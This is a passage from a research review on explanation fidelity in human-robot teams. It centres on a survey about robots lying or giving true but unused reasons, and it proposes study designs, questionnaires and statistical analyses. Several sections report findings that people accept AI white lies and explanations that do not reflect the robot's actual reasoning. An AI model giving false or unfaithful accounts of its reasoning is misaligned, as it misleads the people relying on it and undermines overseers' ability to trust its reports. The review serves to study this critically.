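Chakraborti and Kambhampati made several of their claims more cautious in the published text. In 2018, they called C1 the control group, described the pooled results for C1 and C2 as "almost identical", and wrote that C3 was "significantly more skewed" towards approval. They kept all three phrases in the copy on the conference website. In the published text, they no longer call C1 a control group, and they describe the results for C1 and C2 as "similar" and C3 as "much more skewed". This was a sensible change, since they report no statistical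 test in any version. However, they kept the claim that answers to Q1 and Q2 "did not vary significantly" between groups.

The 2019 paper, however, drops a qualification from the 2018 paper, which concludes that the public is positive towards lying for the greater good, "at least at the abstract level of the thought experiment". The 2019 paper still attributes the result to a thought experiment.

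The wording of Q5 did not change, and both papers describe "massive support" for the true but unused explanation. Yet this finding has had little prominence. Arizona State University's *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, a news article about the conference presentation, reports that the public is positive about AI lying for the greater good and doesn't mention the true explanation. It also makes the results about lying sound more positive than they were. The strongest support was in C3, where a person misleads a robot. When a robot gave a person a false explanation, respondents were no longer positive if the person might find out.

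In a later book from the same laboratory, Sreedharan and colleagues are more careful, writing that it is not clear whether we want AI agents to tell white lies.

### Later studies

No one appears to have published a replication of the survey. Chakraborti and Kambhampati returned to the subject in their paper on how a robot could compute such lies, but they collected no new survey responses.

In the closest later work, *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Kelly and Phillips studied deception more generally. They examined how far people approve of three kinds of deception by robots. Almost 500 people took part, according to George Mason University's *George Mason PhD student looks at deception and human-robot interactions* (2025). External state deception concerns the world outside the robot and includes white lies. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals something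 about itself. In superficial state deception, it gives the impression of an inner state it doesn't have.

Participants disapproved most of the two kinds that concern the robot itself, and were less likely to find a justification for them. They might approve of a lie about the outside world, especially when it served a more important norm. This fits the acceptance of the false explanation at Q3, since the claim about the left door is a lie about the building.

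None of the three kinds of deception covers a true reason that the robot never used, but the differences between them may matter for how a robot phrases such a reason. "I noticed that the two blocks are not connected" is a claim about the robot. If people judge explanations as they judged these deceptions, they may be less forgiving of that claim than the answers to Q5 suggest.

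## When the robot explains and when it is explained to

In the survey by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, support for the true but unused explanation was lowest when one human gave it to another (C1), higher when a robot gave it to a human (C2), and highest when a human gave it to a robot (C3). The participant's role also differed between groups. Participants in C1 and C3 were the explainers, so agreeing with Q5 meant permitting something they would do themselves, while participants in C2 judged what a robot told someone else.

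No group covered the usual case, in which a robot explains its plan to the person who judges the explanation. Everyone had general instructions to take the role of one of the teammates, so some people in C2 may have pictured themselves as the puzzled human. Even then, they knew more than a real teammate, who would hear only the remark about the two blocks. They had already read about the rubble and knew that the remark had played no part in the planning.

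### What the three groups can separate

The possible influences can be written as a sum. Let *b* be the percentage of people who approve when they watch one human give the explanation to another. Let *s* be the change when the speaker is a robot, *l* the change when the listener is a robot, and *p* the change when participants judge their own conduct. If these effects simply add up, support in the three groups is:

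C1 = *b* + *p*

C2 = *b* + *s*

C3 = *b* + *p* + *l*

Subtracting C1 from the other two gives:

C2 − C1 = *s* − *p*

C3 − C1 = *l*

If the reported increases are percentage points, *s* − *p* is 10 and *l* is 20. The survey therefore doesn't separate the effect of a robot speaker, *s*, from *p*. If people judge themselves as they judge others, *p* is 0 and a robot speaker gains 10 points. If they are 15 points more lenient with themselves, the robot gains 25 points, and if they are 10 points stricter, it gains nothing. The difference may also be due to chance, since 10 points is only five people in a group of about 50.

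C1 and C3 make a better comparison, because the participant is the explainer in both. A general habit of excusing oneself would raise support equally in both groups. The habit could produce a difference between them only if people excuse themselves more readily when talking to a robot. If *q* is this extra leniency, C3 − C1 becomes *l* + *q*, and the survey cannot separate *l* from *q* either.

### Why people might permit more towards a robot

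People may think they owe a robot less candour than they owe a person. A colleague can reasonably expect to hear how someone reached a decision, but few people would feel they owe a piece of equipment that explanation. On this view, it doesn't matter whether the robot suffers or whether the explanation helps it.

Alternatively, people may object to an unused reason because of its effect on the listener. A person who finds out may feel patronised, or may waste effort because of it. A robot presumably has no feelings to hurt, and people may not count its lost time as a harm. Chakraborti and Kambhampati make similar guesses. They write that a robot does not have to feel sad about a lie that improved the team's performance, and they suggest that participants in the path-blocking scenario gave the robot's losses less weight than the human's gains.

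People may also think a robot needs only what works. A human teammate may want to know how the searcher thinks, to learn from it or to decide how much to rely on the searcher next time. But people may assume that a robot just adds the fact about the two blocks to its map and carries on, without needing the searcher's reasoning.

The higher support may instead come from participants being lenient with themselves. A robot cannot reproach anyone or think less of them, so people may allow themselves things with a robot that they would criticise in a colleague. If so, C3 measures how people excuse their own conduct, so it doesn't show their general view of what one may tell robots.

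The survey's other scenarios give only a little evidence about these accounts, because participants gave ratings but no reasons. If people felt they owed robots less candour in general, they should have been readier to tell a robot that an unsearched area was clear. But answers to that question were similar in all three groups, perhaps because participants were thinking of the victims, who could be lying in that area whoever the listener was. Blocking a teammate's path delays the teammate but involves no statement, so candour is hardly relevant. Participants were readier to do this to a robot than to a human, which fits better with the idea that a robot's losses do not count as harm.

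### A design that would tell the accounts apart

A full experiment would vary whether the explainer is a human or a robot, whether the explainee is a human or a robot, and whether the participant is the explainer, the explainee or an observer. That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, but four are impossible because a human participant cannot be the robot.

| Explainer | Explainee | Participant's position | Group in the survey |
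|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Another human | Explainer | C1 |
| Participant | Robot | Explainer | C3 |
| Another human | Participant | Explainee | None |
| Robot | Participant | Explainee | None |
| Human | Another human | Observer | None |
| Human | Robot | Observer | None |
| Robot | Human | Observer | C2 |
| Robot | Another robot | Observer | None |

Four of these cells are enough to test whether people are excusing themselves: the participant explains to a human, explains to a robot, watches another human explain to a human, and watches another human explain to a robot. Self-excuse explains none of the difference (*q* = 0) if observers are also 20 points more lenient when the listener is a robot, and all of it if they are equally lenient with either listener. The survey already has two of these cells, but researchers should run all four together, since people recruited today may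 differ from the 2018 participants.

Separating the other three accounts requires changing the story rather than the roles, because all three predict more leniency towards a robot listener, whoever is explaining. In a harmless version, the teammate never learns that the reason was unused and loses nothing by hearing it. In a harmful version, a rescue crew later clears the pile of rubble on the 8-move route. A teammate who had heard about the individual piles would know that this route was open again, but one who had heard only that the two blocks are not connected would take the 14-move detour, wasting six moves but endangering no one.

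| Account | Harmless version | Costly version |
|---|---|---|
| People owe a robot less candour | More approval with a robot listener | More approval with a robot listener |
| An unused reason cannot hurt a robot | No difference | More approval with a robot listener |
| A robot needs only what works | More approval with a robot listener | No difference |
| People excuse themselves with robots | A difference only when participants judge themselves | A difference only when participants judge themselves |

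Anyone who cares only about harm should treat the two listeners alike in the harmless version, because the human isn't harmed either. Anyone who thinks a robot needs only an explanation that works has no reason to treat it differently in the harmful version, because there the explanation no longer works. Real participants will hold mixtures of these views, so the differences will probably change in size rather than appear or disappear.

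The smallest design therefore needs eight groups, for four combinations of roles in two versions, and far more than 147 people. Each group should also rate the list of all three piles as a baseline. People might rate every explanation, used or unused, 20 points higher when the listener is a robot, and without the baseline the researchers would mistake this general tolerance for a view about fidelity.

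A robot designer may care more about two other cells, in which the participant hears the same words of explanation from a human in one and a robot in the other. Comparing them shows the effect of having a robot speaker, since the participant is the listener in both. Participants should hear the explanation before learning that the speaker had not used that reasoning, because a real listener would find out in that order.

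### Experiments in which participants took one side

The experiments below concern explanation in general and did not vary its fidelity, but several of them put participants in positions that the survey left out.

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two experiments on model reconciliation with 12 maps of a damaged building. In the first, the map study mentioned earlier, 22 students were the explainers. The 12 who did not have to be brief mostly reported every difference between the real map and their teammate's, including those irrelevant to the plan. People apparently volunteer more than the listener needs when communication is easy. In the survey, participants read that communication was limited. Without that information, they might have had no reason to accept a summary.

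Some of these students also left out facts that a listener could infer by watching the plan succeed. For example, if the robot drives down a corridor, the corridor must be clear. Leaving out such facts is safe with a human listener, but someone explaining to a robot, as in C3, would need to know whether its software can make the same inference.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander outside the building and received explanations from a simulated robot. They earned 50 points for correctly judging whether a plan was the best one or merely workable, lost 20 for a wrong answer, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for an explanation usually judged the plan correctly. But about 40% of the time, participants did not ask even though the plan looked wasteful on their own map, and about a third of the time, they asked for an explanation of a plan that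 was already the best on that map.

Here the robot explains to the participant, a case missing from the survey. But the researchers measured whether the explanation worked, not whether participants thought the robot should have given it. All the explanations consisted of real differences between the maps, and nobody told participants whether the planner had used those differences. The results suggest that listeners can evaluate a plan from facts about the building alone. They don't show whether listeners would care if they learned that the robot had reasoned differently.

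### The same words from a human and from a robot

In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026), participants always received the explanation, from either a human or a robot. HRI is human-robot interaction, and phantom costs are the hidden motives and risks that people imagine behind an offer that seems too generous. The 292 Americans in the analysis saw a picture of either a person or Nao, a small humanoid robot, and read that the speaker offered them a cookie, in some cases with $2 for eating it. The speaker always explained that it had just had food with friends and there were cookies left over.

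On a seven-point scale, participants rated this explanation's plausibility at 5.45 on average when the human gave it and 2.75 when the robot did. Those who found it more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions, trusted the speaker more and were more likely to take the cookie. These links may not be causal, because the researchers did not vary plausibility separately and asked about it only after participants had decided about the cookie. Those who had turned it down may have rated the explanation as less plausible to fit their decision.

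The experiment shows that an explanation people believe from a human can fail to convince them when it comes from a robot. It doesn't test true reasons that the robot didn't use, because a robot's explanation about eating with friends is presumably false. A human searcher with a map can easily claim to have noticed that two blocks are not connected. A listener may doubt the same claim from a robot that plans one position at a time, even if they would have accepted that the blocks are not connected.

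The same three researchers report a larger experiment, with 664 participants, in *The Role of Agent’s Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (2026). A human or one of five robots offered a driver a parking spot, and in half the cases added an unexplained $10. People were most suspicious of the human (4.79 out of 7) and less suspicious of Geminoid, a robot that looks almost exactly like him (4.08). They were even less suspicious of the four less human-like robots. The $10 raised suspicion of the human and all five robots.

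Participants also wrote why they thought the speaker had made the offer. They often attributed a robot's ordinary offer to its programming or its job. When the robot added the $10, they were more likely to mention what it wanted or intended. A listener may therefore take a robot's explanation at face value while it sounds normal, and start looking for motives once something seems odd.

This would fit the higher support in C2, since people who suspect a robot less might also permit it more. But the parking experiment used only one photograph of a human, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. Participants rated him as disturbing as his robot double and more disturbing than the other four robots. Some of the extra suspicion may be due to this photograph, or to wariness of any stranger who calls out to passing drivers.

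Some participants imagined that a person was controlling the robot remotely, and their suspicion of that person rose almost one for one with their suspicion of the robot. In the survey, people in C2 may similarly have been judging the programmer, because someone programmed the robot to give a reason it hadn't used.

### What people expect a robot to say

The psychologists Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle studied how people explain robots' behaviour by analysing explanations people gave in their own words. Thellman and de Graaf write in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that such work suggests people explain a robot's behaviour much as they explain a human's, by what it believes and wants. Thellman and de Graaf recommend that robots explain their intentional actions in these terms too. They add that people don't want a complete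 account of every belief, goal and rejected action that a system tracked.

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested whether a robot's looks affect the explanations people expect from it. They showed 180 people in the UK a picture of one of three household robots, with 60 people per robot. The robots were a mobile machine with one arm, Nao, and Nadine, which looks like a woman. Each participant saw ten household actions and wrote the explanation they would expect from the robot for each. Most of the 1,800 explanations implied that the robot could know, want or perceive something. The share was 64% for the one-armed machine, 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. The association with appearance was statistically significant but weak, with a rank correlation of 0.18.

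The participants imagined themselves as listeners, and the researchers described the robots only as autonomous helpers, without saying how they made decisions. The participants therefore could not show a preference for the real reason over another good one. Kopecka and Such also caution that people may expect one kind of explanation but prefer another, or find another more useful.

One distinction in their coding does matter for fidelity. Some participants stated only a fact about the kitchen ("The fridge was empty"), while others also said how the robot found something out (it "saw creases in the fabric"). A remark about two unconnected blocks can take either form. If listeners expect a robot to report what it knows and perceives, they may hear even a plain statement of fact as a report of its reasoning, and may do so slightly more often when the robot looks human.

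Kopecka and Such found that only two of 1,800 expected explanations explicitly compared the action with an alternative. This is probably because of the actions chosen, since hanging up washing does not usually surprise anyone. In the damaged building, by contrast, the teammate's whole question is why the searcher did not take the shorter route. Designers should be careful about applying findings from household chores to disputes about plans.

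Other research concerns when people want an explanation and why. In the pre-registered study *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, 186 participants watched 16 videos, ranging from successful interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do, and indicated whether and how the robot should communicate. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, Han and Yanco (2020) studied a robot that could not pick up an object it was supposed to hand over. Participants thought the robot should explain itself and not rely on non-verbal cues. If it could not do what they had asked, they wanted to be able to fix it.

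Neither study compared reasons the robot had used in its planning with reasons it had not, but a listener who wants to fix the robot has a practical reason to care about the difference. Suppose the robot explains a failure by saying that the object is slippery. This may be true, and it would make the failure understandable. But if a camera fault caused the failure, the person will dry the object, ask again and get the same result.

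### Whether people think a robot can tell when someone misleads it

The idea that an unused reason cannot hurt a robot depends on what people believe about robots' minds. Thellman and de Graaf describe an experiment in which 155 participants watched a video of a person trying to trick Pepper, a humanoid robot, by distracting it and moving a ball from under one cup to another. About 29 participants (19%) explained the robot's behaviour by saying that it believed the person was deceiving it.

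By this measure, most people did not treat the robot as aware of the trick, which fits with greater leniency towards a robot listener. If harm is what matters, the 19% who did should be less lenient. The researchers did not ask participants whether tricking the robot was acceptable, but they found that these people were less willing to accept unfair offers from the robot in a later negotiation over resources. Beliefs about a robot's mind are therefore linked to how people deal with it, though not necessarily to how honest they think they should be. Researchers repeating C3 could ask participants whether the robot would know they had misled it, and compare those who say yes with those who say no.

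Such a question needs careful wording. Datteri (2025) notes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that few studies of human-robot interaction explicitly investigate whether people believe that robots have minds. Many more record how people attribute mental states to them. Someone can say that a robot "wants" to charge its battery without believing that it wants anything, because the word is a convenient way to predict what the robot will do. If people talk about robots this way, their descriptions are little evidence of whether they think a robot can suffer from a lie.

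### Whether people hold robots to a stricter standard

There is a wider debate about whether people demand more transparency from machines than from each other, and whether they should. If people were stricter with robots about giving unused reasons, support should have been lower in C2 than in C1, but it was higher. C1 participants were judging themselves, so people could still be stricter with robots than with other humans, but only if they were more than 10 points stricter with themselves than with others. This is possible, since people may not like to admit that they would give a colleague a reason they had not used. But if people tend to excuse themselves, the gap between their leniency with robots and with other humans must be even larger than the raw difference between C2 and C1.

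The parking experiment also found that people were more lenient towards robots, while the cookie experiment found that they believed what a robot said less. These results are compatible because people can suspect a robot of fewer bad intentions and still reject an explanation that doesn't fit what they think a robot is. An apparently stricter standard for robots may sometimes be an ordinary standard combined with different beliefs about what robots can do.

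People also justify their choices with reasons they put together afterwards. Chakraborti and Kambhampati give the example of a doctor, who may explain something more simply to a patient than to a colleague. Few patients would call the simpler explanation dishonest just because it isn't how the doctor reached the diagnosis. If a robot's summary is equally accurate, it seems arbitrary to hold it to a stricter standard only because a machine produced it.

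The two authors acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Doctors and patients have well-defined roles and expectations, which human-robot teams generally lack. They also point out that support for withholding information from patients has fallen considerably over time, so medical practice is not a fixed standard to copy.

There are also practical reasons to ask more of robots than of people. A planner can save a record of how it found its plan, whereas a person often cannot say how an idea came to them. A company may also install the same explanation software in thousands of robots, so one misleading phrase can reach far more people than one colleague's habit of tidying up their reasons. These are reasons to keep the record and let people consult it, but they do not require the robot to recite it to a teammate in the middle of a search. Someone could agree with Q5 and still want the record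 kept, but the survey did not ask about that.

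## Measuring acceptance and reading the numbers

To measure whether people accept an explanation that gives a reason the robot didn't use, researchers have to tell participants what the robot did use, check that they understood this, and ask separately about truth, comprehension, satisfaction and trust.

Participants cannot measure fidelity. *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* (Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues) concludes that users' perceptions are no basis for evaluating faithfulness, its usual word for fidelity. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, 2025) cites a classification that puts faithfulness among the measures that need no users. A questionnaire can only show what people believe about fidelity and whether they mind a lack of it.

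### Keeping the sentence and changing the planner

None of the reasons in the 2018 survey was one the searcher had used. Adding the list of three piles would supply such a reason, but the list is longer than the remark about the two blocks, so length might affect which one people prefer.

A cleaner test keeps the robot's explanation the same and changes how the robot planned. Suppose one robot first works out which areas of its map connect. It finds no connection between the two blocks in the upper part, so it looks for a route through the lower part. A second robot searches position by position and never considers areas. Both find the same 14-move route, and both tell the teammate that the two blocks are not connected in the upper part. The explanation is equally true, short and useful from either robot, but only the first robot used that fact to plan. If people accept the explanation less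 from the second robot, they probably care whether it reflects the robot's actual reasoning.

The researchers randomly assign each participant to one robot, state plainly how it planned, and check that the participant understood. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave participants a five-question quiz on the instructions and removed anyone who made a mistake. That was safe because they did it before assigning people to groups. Here the check has to come after the assignment, and more people may fail it in one group than in the other. Removing them could leave groups that differ in more than the description of the robot's planning. It is better to show the description again, let people correct their answer, and keep everyone in the main analysis.

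The check also draws attention to the planning, which a teammate in the middle of a search might never think about. The study will therefore measure how much people mind the difference once someone has pointed it out. A third group that reads nothing about the planning would show what people assume by default. A robot that reasons about areas may also seem cleverer, and this difference between the stories is hard to remove. Asking participants how capable the robot is would help to detect it.

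### A questionnaire for the detour

Everyone reads the same opening:

> A robot and a person are searching a damaged building. The robot takes a route of 14 moves. The person's map shows a shorter route through the left door, so the person asks why the robot isn't taking it. Rubble blocks all the shorter routes.

Half of the participants then read the first of these paragraphs, and half read the second:

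> The robot worked out which areas of the building connect. It found that the left and right blocks don't connect in the upper part, and it used this to choose its route.

> The robot planned its route by checking positions on its map one at a time. It did not work out which areas of the building connect or use any such fact to choose its route.

The ending is again the same for everyone:

> The robot answers: "The left and right blocks have no connection in the upper part of the building." This is correct.

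| Question or statement | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the robot use this fact to choose its route? | Yes, no, not sure | Whether the participant took in the story |
| 2. It is fine for the robot to give this explanation. | Five points | Acceptance |
| 3. The robot should not have given this explanation. | Five points | Acceptance, reversed |
| 4. What the robot said about the building is true. | Five points | Belief |
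| 5. Can anyone cross between the blocks in the upper part? | Yes, no, not sure | Comprehension |
| 6. This explanation would satisfy me if I were the teammate. | Five points | Satisfaction |
| 7. I would trust this robot to plan the next route. | Five points | Trust |
| 8. The explanation describes how the robot planned its route. | Five points | Perceived fidelity |
| 9. Why did you answer statement 2 as you did? | Own words | Reasons |

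The five points run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The acceptance rating comes right after the check so that thinking about trust or satisfaction cannot influence it. Question 5 has a right answer because people can feel that they understand something when they don't.

The second group's answers to statements 2 and 8 are the most informative. Someone who agrees with 2 and disagrees with 8 knows that the robot planned differently and accepts the explanation anyway. Someone who agrees with both may have lost track of the story or think that a summary of the rubble's effect is close enough to a description of the planning. The answers to question 9 should help distinguish these two possibilities.

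Statement 3 identifies people who agree with everything. It also provides a second measure of acceptance. Silva and colleagues warn that analysing a single rating item can lead to premature conclusions, and the 2018 survey had only one statement about the unused reason.

People may not judge each statement separately. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios for qualities such as completeness, consistency and trust, and most of the average ratings rose and fell together. A low opinion of one quality may lower the ratings of the others. If the second robot scores lower on everything, the ratings alone will not show which quality people disliked first, but because participants are randomly assigned, we can at least attribute the lower scores to the paragraph about planning.

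### What existing questionnaires capture

Researchers could use a ready-made questionnaire instead. In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) had people judge a phone assistant that unexpectedly bought its user a bus ticket. In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019) tested explanations from a shopping robot that could afford only one of the two things its user wanted and had a rule against stealing.

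Three other questionnaires suit AI systems more generally. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) presents the Explanation Satisfaction scale. *Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2019) presents the System Causability Scale, which adapts a well-known questionnaire about how easy software is to use. Silva and colleagues drew on both for their own questionnaire.

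| Source | Format | Closest it comes to fidelity | What it mainly captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winikoff and Sidorenko | Three statements on seven points, and one on trust | The explanation is "a valid explanation of the software's behaviour" | Believability, adequacy and clarity |
| Kasenberg and colleagues | Three statements on five points | "I understand how the robot makes decisions" | Clarity, felt understanding and trust |
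| *Metrics for Explainable AI* | Agreement ratings | Whether users feel they understand the system | Satisfaction |
| Holzinger and colleagues | Ten statements on five points | The explanations "helped me to understand causality" | Usefulness and clarity |
| Silva and colleagues | 30 statements on seven points, or a short form of 14 | "I understood the agent's reasoning" | Usability, felt understanding and ability to predict |

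None of these includes a question about whether the system used the reason it gave. Winikoff and Sidorenko include a statement that the explanation is "acceptable", but they define "acceptable" as being a valid explanation of the software's behaviour. Someone could deny that the remark about the two blocks is a valid explanation of what the second robot did and still think it is all right for the robot to say it. They define "believable" as meaning that one can imagine a human giving the answer, so that statement is awkward to use for comparing human and robot speakers.

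Their five explanations were also different selections from one set of beliefs, goals and "valuings" (what the assistant thought mattered to the user, such as a quick journey), so they differed in completeness but not in whether the assistant had used their contents. The separate ratings were still worthwhile, because the fullest explanation did better than the two without valuings on comprehensibility and acceptability, but not on believability.

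Kasenberg and colleagues' results show that people can mistake clear wording for insight into a robot's reasoning. Two of their three groups read explanations with the same content, one in natural English and the other in a nearly literal translation of logical formulas. The natural English group agreed more strongly that they understood how the robot made decisions. Since both versions described the same rules, the difference reflects how clear the explanations were, not how accurately they described the robot's reasoning.

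*Metrics for Explainable AI* defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system or process. An explanation that cites a reason the planner didn't use could score well on this even if it gave the listener a false picture of the planner. The satisfaction scale is meant for users, although Silva and colleagues describe it as a tool for experts. Their description better fits a separate checklist that Hoffman and colleagues wrote for researchers who did not build the system.

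Holzinger and colleagues deliberately leave fidelity out. They distinguish explainability, which concerns the parts of a model that contributed to a result, from causability, which concerns how well an explanation gives a user causal understanding. Their scale measures only causability. A teammate could strongly agree that the remark about the blocks helped them to understand causality, because it conveys what the rubble did to the building. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024) also lists a different definition, in which causability concerns the link between a model's inputs and its predictions. That definition is closer to fidelity.

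The scale's score is the sum of the ten ratings divided by 50, so strongly disagreeing with every item still gives a score of 0.2, and neutral ratings throughout give 0.6. Holzinger and colleagues illustrated the scale with one doctor, whose ratings gave a tool for estimating the risk of heart disease a score of 0.86. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), the ten-item scale has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine.

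In Silva and colleagues' study, the researchers wrote the agent's explanations themselves, and they note that explanations in this field do not necessarily reflect how a model decides. Their questionnaire looks most like a test of fidelity, since about a third of its 30 statements concern how the agent reached its answer, but the 286 participants were rating how well they understood a decision process that had not produced the explanations. On a scale from 30 to 210, people who saw no explanations gave the agent an average of 158, well above the midpoint of 120. The average was 177 for the best-rated kind of explanation and 145 for a table of probabilities.

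Silva and colleagues showed some participants the agent's probabilities for all four answers, such as 85%, 10%, 5% and 0%, and told others that 85% of experts agreed on the suggested answer. The second group agreed much more strongly that they understood the reasoning behind the suggestion. The researchers think people could infer from the statement about experts that the agent had followed the majority. People seem to assume a decision process when the wording suggests one, whether or not the agent used it.

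### How precise the survey's percentages are

Chakraborti and Kambhampati give no margins of error, so the intervals and sample sizes below were calculated for this report from their group sizes and percentages.

In C1, 15% of 49 people were opposed. If that was seven people, and the sample was random, the plausible range for the true share of opponents (the 95% interval) is about 7% to 27%. The participants were paid volunteers from one website, so the real uncertainty is larger. Opponents are still probably a minority, but it is less certain that supporters are a majority. "More than half" could mean as few as 25 people, which gives an interval of about 37% to 64%.

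Comparing the groups requires an assumption, because the "+10%" for C2 and the "+20%" for C3 are ambiguous. Suppose that support was 55% in C1, 65% in C2 and 75% in C3. For two groups with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ and sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the 95% margin of error on the difference is approximately:

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
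|---|---|---|
| C1 to C2 | 10, give or take 19 | −9 to 29 |
| C1 to C3 | 20, give or take 19 | 1 to 39 |
| C2 to C3 | 10, give or take 18 | −8 to 28 |

Only the interval for C1 to C3 excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Three comparisons are more likely than one to produce a difference by chance. The usual correction for this widens the margin for C1 to C3 to about 23 points, and that interval then includes zero too.

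The strength of the evidence depends on how the percentages are read. If the increases are proportional, support rises from 55% in C1 to about 61% in C2 and 66% in C3, and none of the three differences is distinguishable from zero. But if C3 was 20 points above C2, support in C3 was 85%. The difference from C1 would then be 30 points, give or take 17, which is fairly strong evidence. The raw counts would show which reading is correct.

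### How many people a new study needs

The sample size depends mostly on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Power is the probability that a study will find a difference of a given size if it exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people in each group is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Detecting a rise from 55% to 65% takes about 370 people per group, and a rise from 55% to 75% takes about 85. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference.

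With about 50 people per group, the 2018 survey had roughly a one in six chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, and a slightly better than even chance of detecting one of 20. The small gap between C1 and C2 is therefore not good evidence that people treat human and robot explainers alike. Small groups can also make a detected difference look larger than it is, because a difference has to reach about 19 points to be statistically significant. A true difference of 10 points that passed this threshold would look about twice its real size.

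### Two camps and one mean

Some of the survey's statements split participants into supporters and opponents, and an average hides such a split. Suppose that 50 people rate each of two explanations:

| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree (1) | 20 | 0 |
| Disagree (2) | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral (3) | 0 | 50 |
| Agree (4) | 30 | 0 |
| Strongly agree (5) | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 2.8 | 3.0 |
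| Share who agree | 60% | 0% |

B has the higher mean rating, although nobody agrees with B. A has majority support, but a designer who chooses it should expect strong objections from two people in five. The median (the middle rating) can also fail to show a split in opinion, as it did for the false report about the searched area.

Using the mean also assumes that the steps between ratings are equal. Holzinger and colleagues warn that this assumption is unsafe, because the ratings have an order but no fixed distance between them. In the example, A has the higher mean if the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" is less than half the size of the others, so the ranking depends on a scoring choice that participants did not make.

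Adding up ratings of different statements creates a similar problem. Someone who fully understands an explanation but strongly objects to it gets the same total as someone who is neutral about both. Acceptance should therefore have its own score, based only on the statements about acceptance.

The simplest remedy is to publish how many people in each group chose each rating. Readers can then see any split and calculate whatever they need. A rank-based test such as the Mann–Whitney test compares two groups using only the order of the ratings. It is based on how often a person from one group gives a higher rating than a person from the other. For example, if 55% of C1 agreed, 30% were neutral and 15% disagreed, and the figures for C2 were 65%, 25% and 10%, then in a random pair with one person from each group, the person from C2 is more favourable 33% of the time, the person from C1 is more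 favourable 22% of the time, and they tie 45% of the time. These figures show the overlap between the groups better than "support is even stronger" does.

Ordinal regression, a common alternative, estimates how a condition changes the odds of giving a rating above each point on the scale. It can account for several factors at once, but the standard version assumes that the condition changes those odds by the same factor at every point. A robot speaker might push some people towards strong agreement and others towards strong disagreement. The estimated effect could then be close to zero, so researchers should also compare the shares of people who accept and who reject in each condition.

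### When each person rates both versions

Showing each participant both robots makes the comparison more precise, provided that the analysis keeps each person's two answers together. Suppose that 50 people judge the same sentence from the robot that used it and from the robot that did not:

| | Accept the unused reason | Do not accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the used reason | 23 | 12 |
| Do not accept the used reason | 3 | 12 |

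Of the 50 people, 35 (70%) accept the used reason and 26 (52%) accept the unused one. Because each person judges both reasons, McNemar's test uses only the people whose verdicts differ. Of these 15 people, 12 accept only the used reason and three accept only the unused one. If fidelity made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. If the verdicts came from two separate groups of 50, the difference would be 18 points, give or take 19, which could easily be chance. For full ratings instead of yes-or-no verdicts, Winikoff and Sidorenko used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also compares ratings from the same person.

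People who see both versions of an explanation can guess what the researchers are interested in, but people who see only one have nothing to compare it with. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), which used the System Causability Scale, suggests that this lack of comparison may be why different versions of the explanations got similar scores. A reasonable compromise is to show both in random order and also analyse the first ratings alone.

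Researchers should decide in advance which comparison matters most. Winikoff and Sidorenko lowered their significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.005 because comparing five explanations in pairs requires ten tests. But they compared each pair on three qualities, and correcting for all 30 tests would lower the threshold to about 0.0017. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend registering hypotheses before the study, justifying the sample size with a power calculation, and correcting for multiple comparisons.

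### Comparing humans and robots fairly

Ratings of the used reason provide the baseline for comparing human and robot speakers. Suppose that acceptance came out as follows:

| Speaker | Used reason | Unused reason | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Robot | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

People favour the robot over the human by 15 points when each gives an unused reason, but only five of those points concern fidelity, because people also favour the robot by 10 points when each gives the real one. Researchers should compare how much acceptance each loses by giving an unused reason instead of the real one, and test the difference between those losses directly. A significant loss for the human and a non-significant one for the robot would not show that the losses differ, because the two results could fall just either side of the significance threshold.

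This comparison needs a large sample, because it combines the uncertainty of four percentages. If acceptance is around 60% in every group, detecting a 10-point difference between the losses takes about 750 people in each of four groups, or 3,000 in all. The comparison would need fewer people if each person judged both the used and the unused reason from a single speaker, especially if most people gave the same verdict on both.

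## Whether trust and behaviour depend on getting the real reason

People who say in a survey that a robot may give a reason it didn't use may still rely less on a robot that does so, while people who object may follow it anyway. Several experiments measured what people did after an explanation, or how much they then trusted the machine. None of them gave people the same true explanation and varied only whether the machine had used it. They tested reasons that were nearly empty, random or false, so their results apply to true but unused reasons only to the extent that the two are similar.

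### Reasons that say almost nothing

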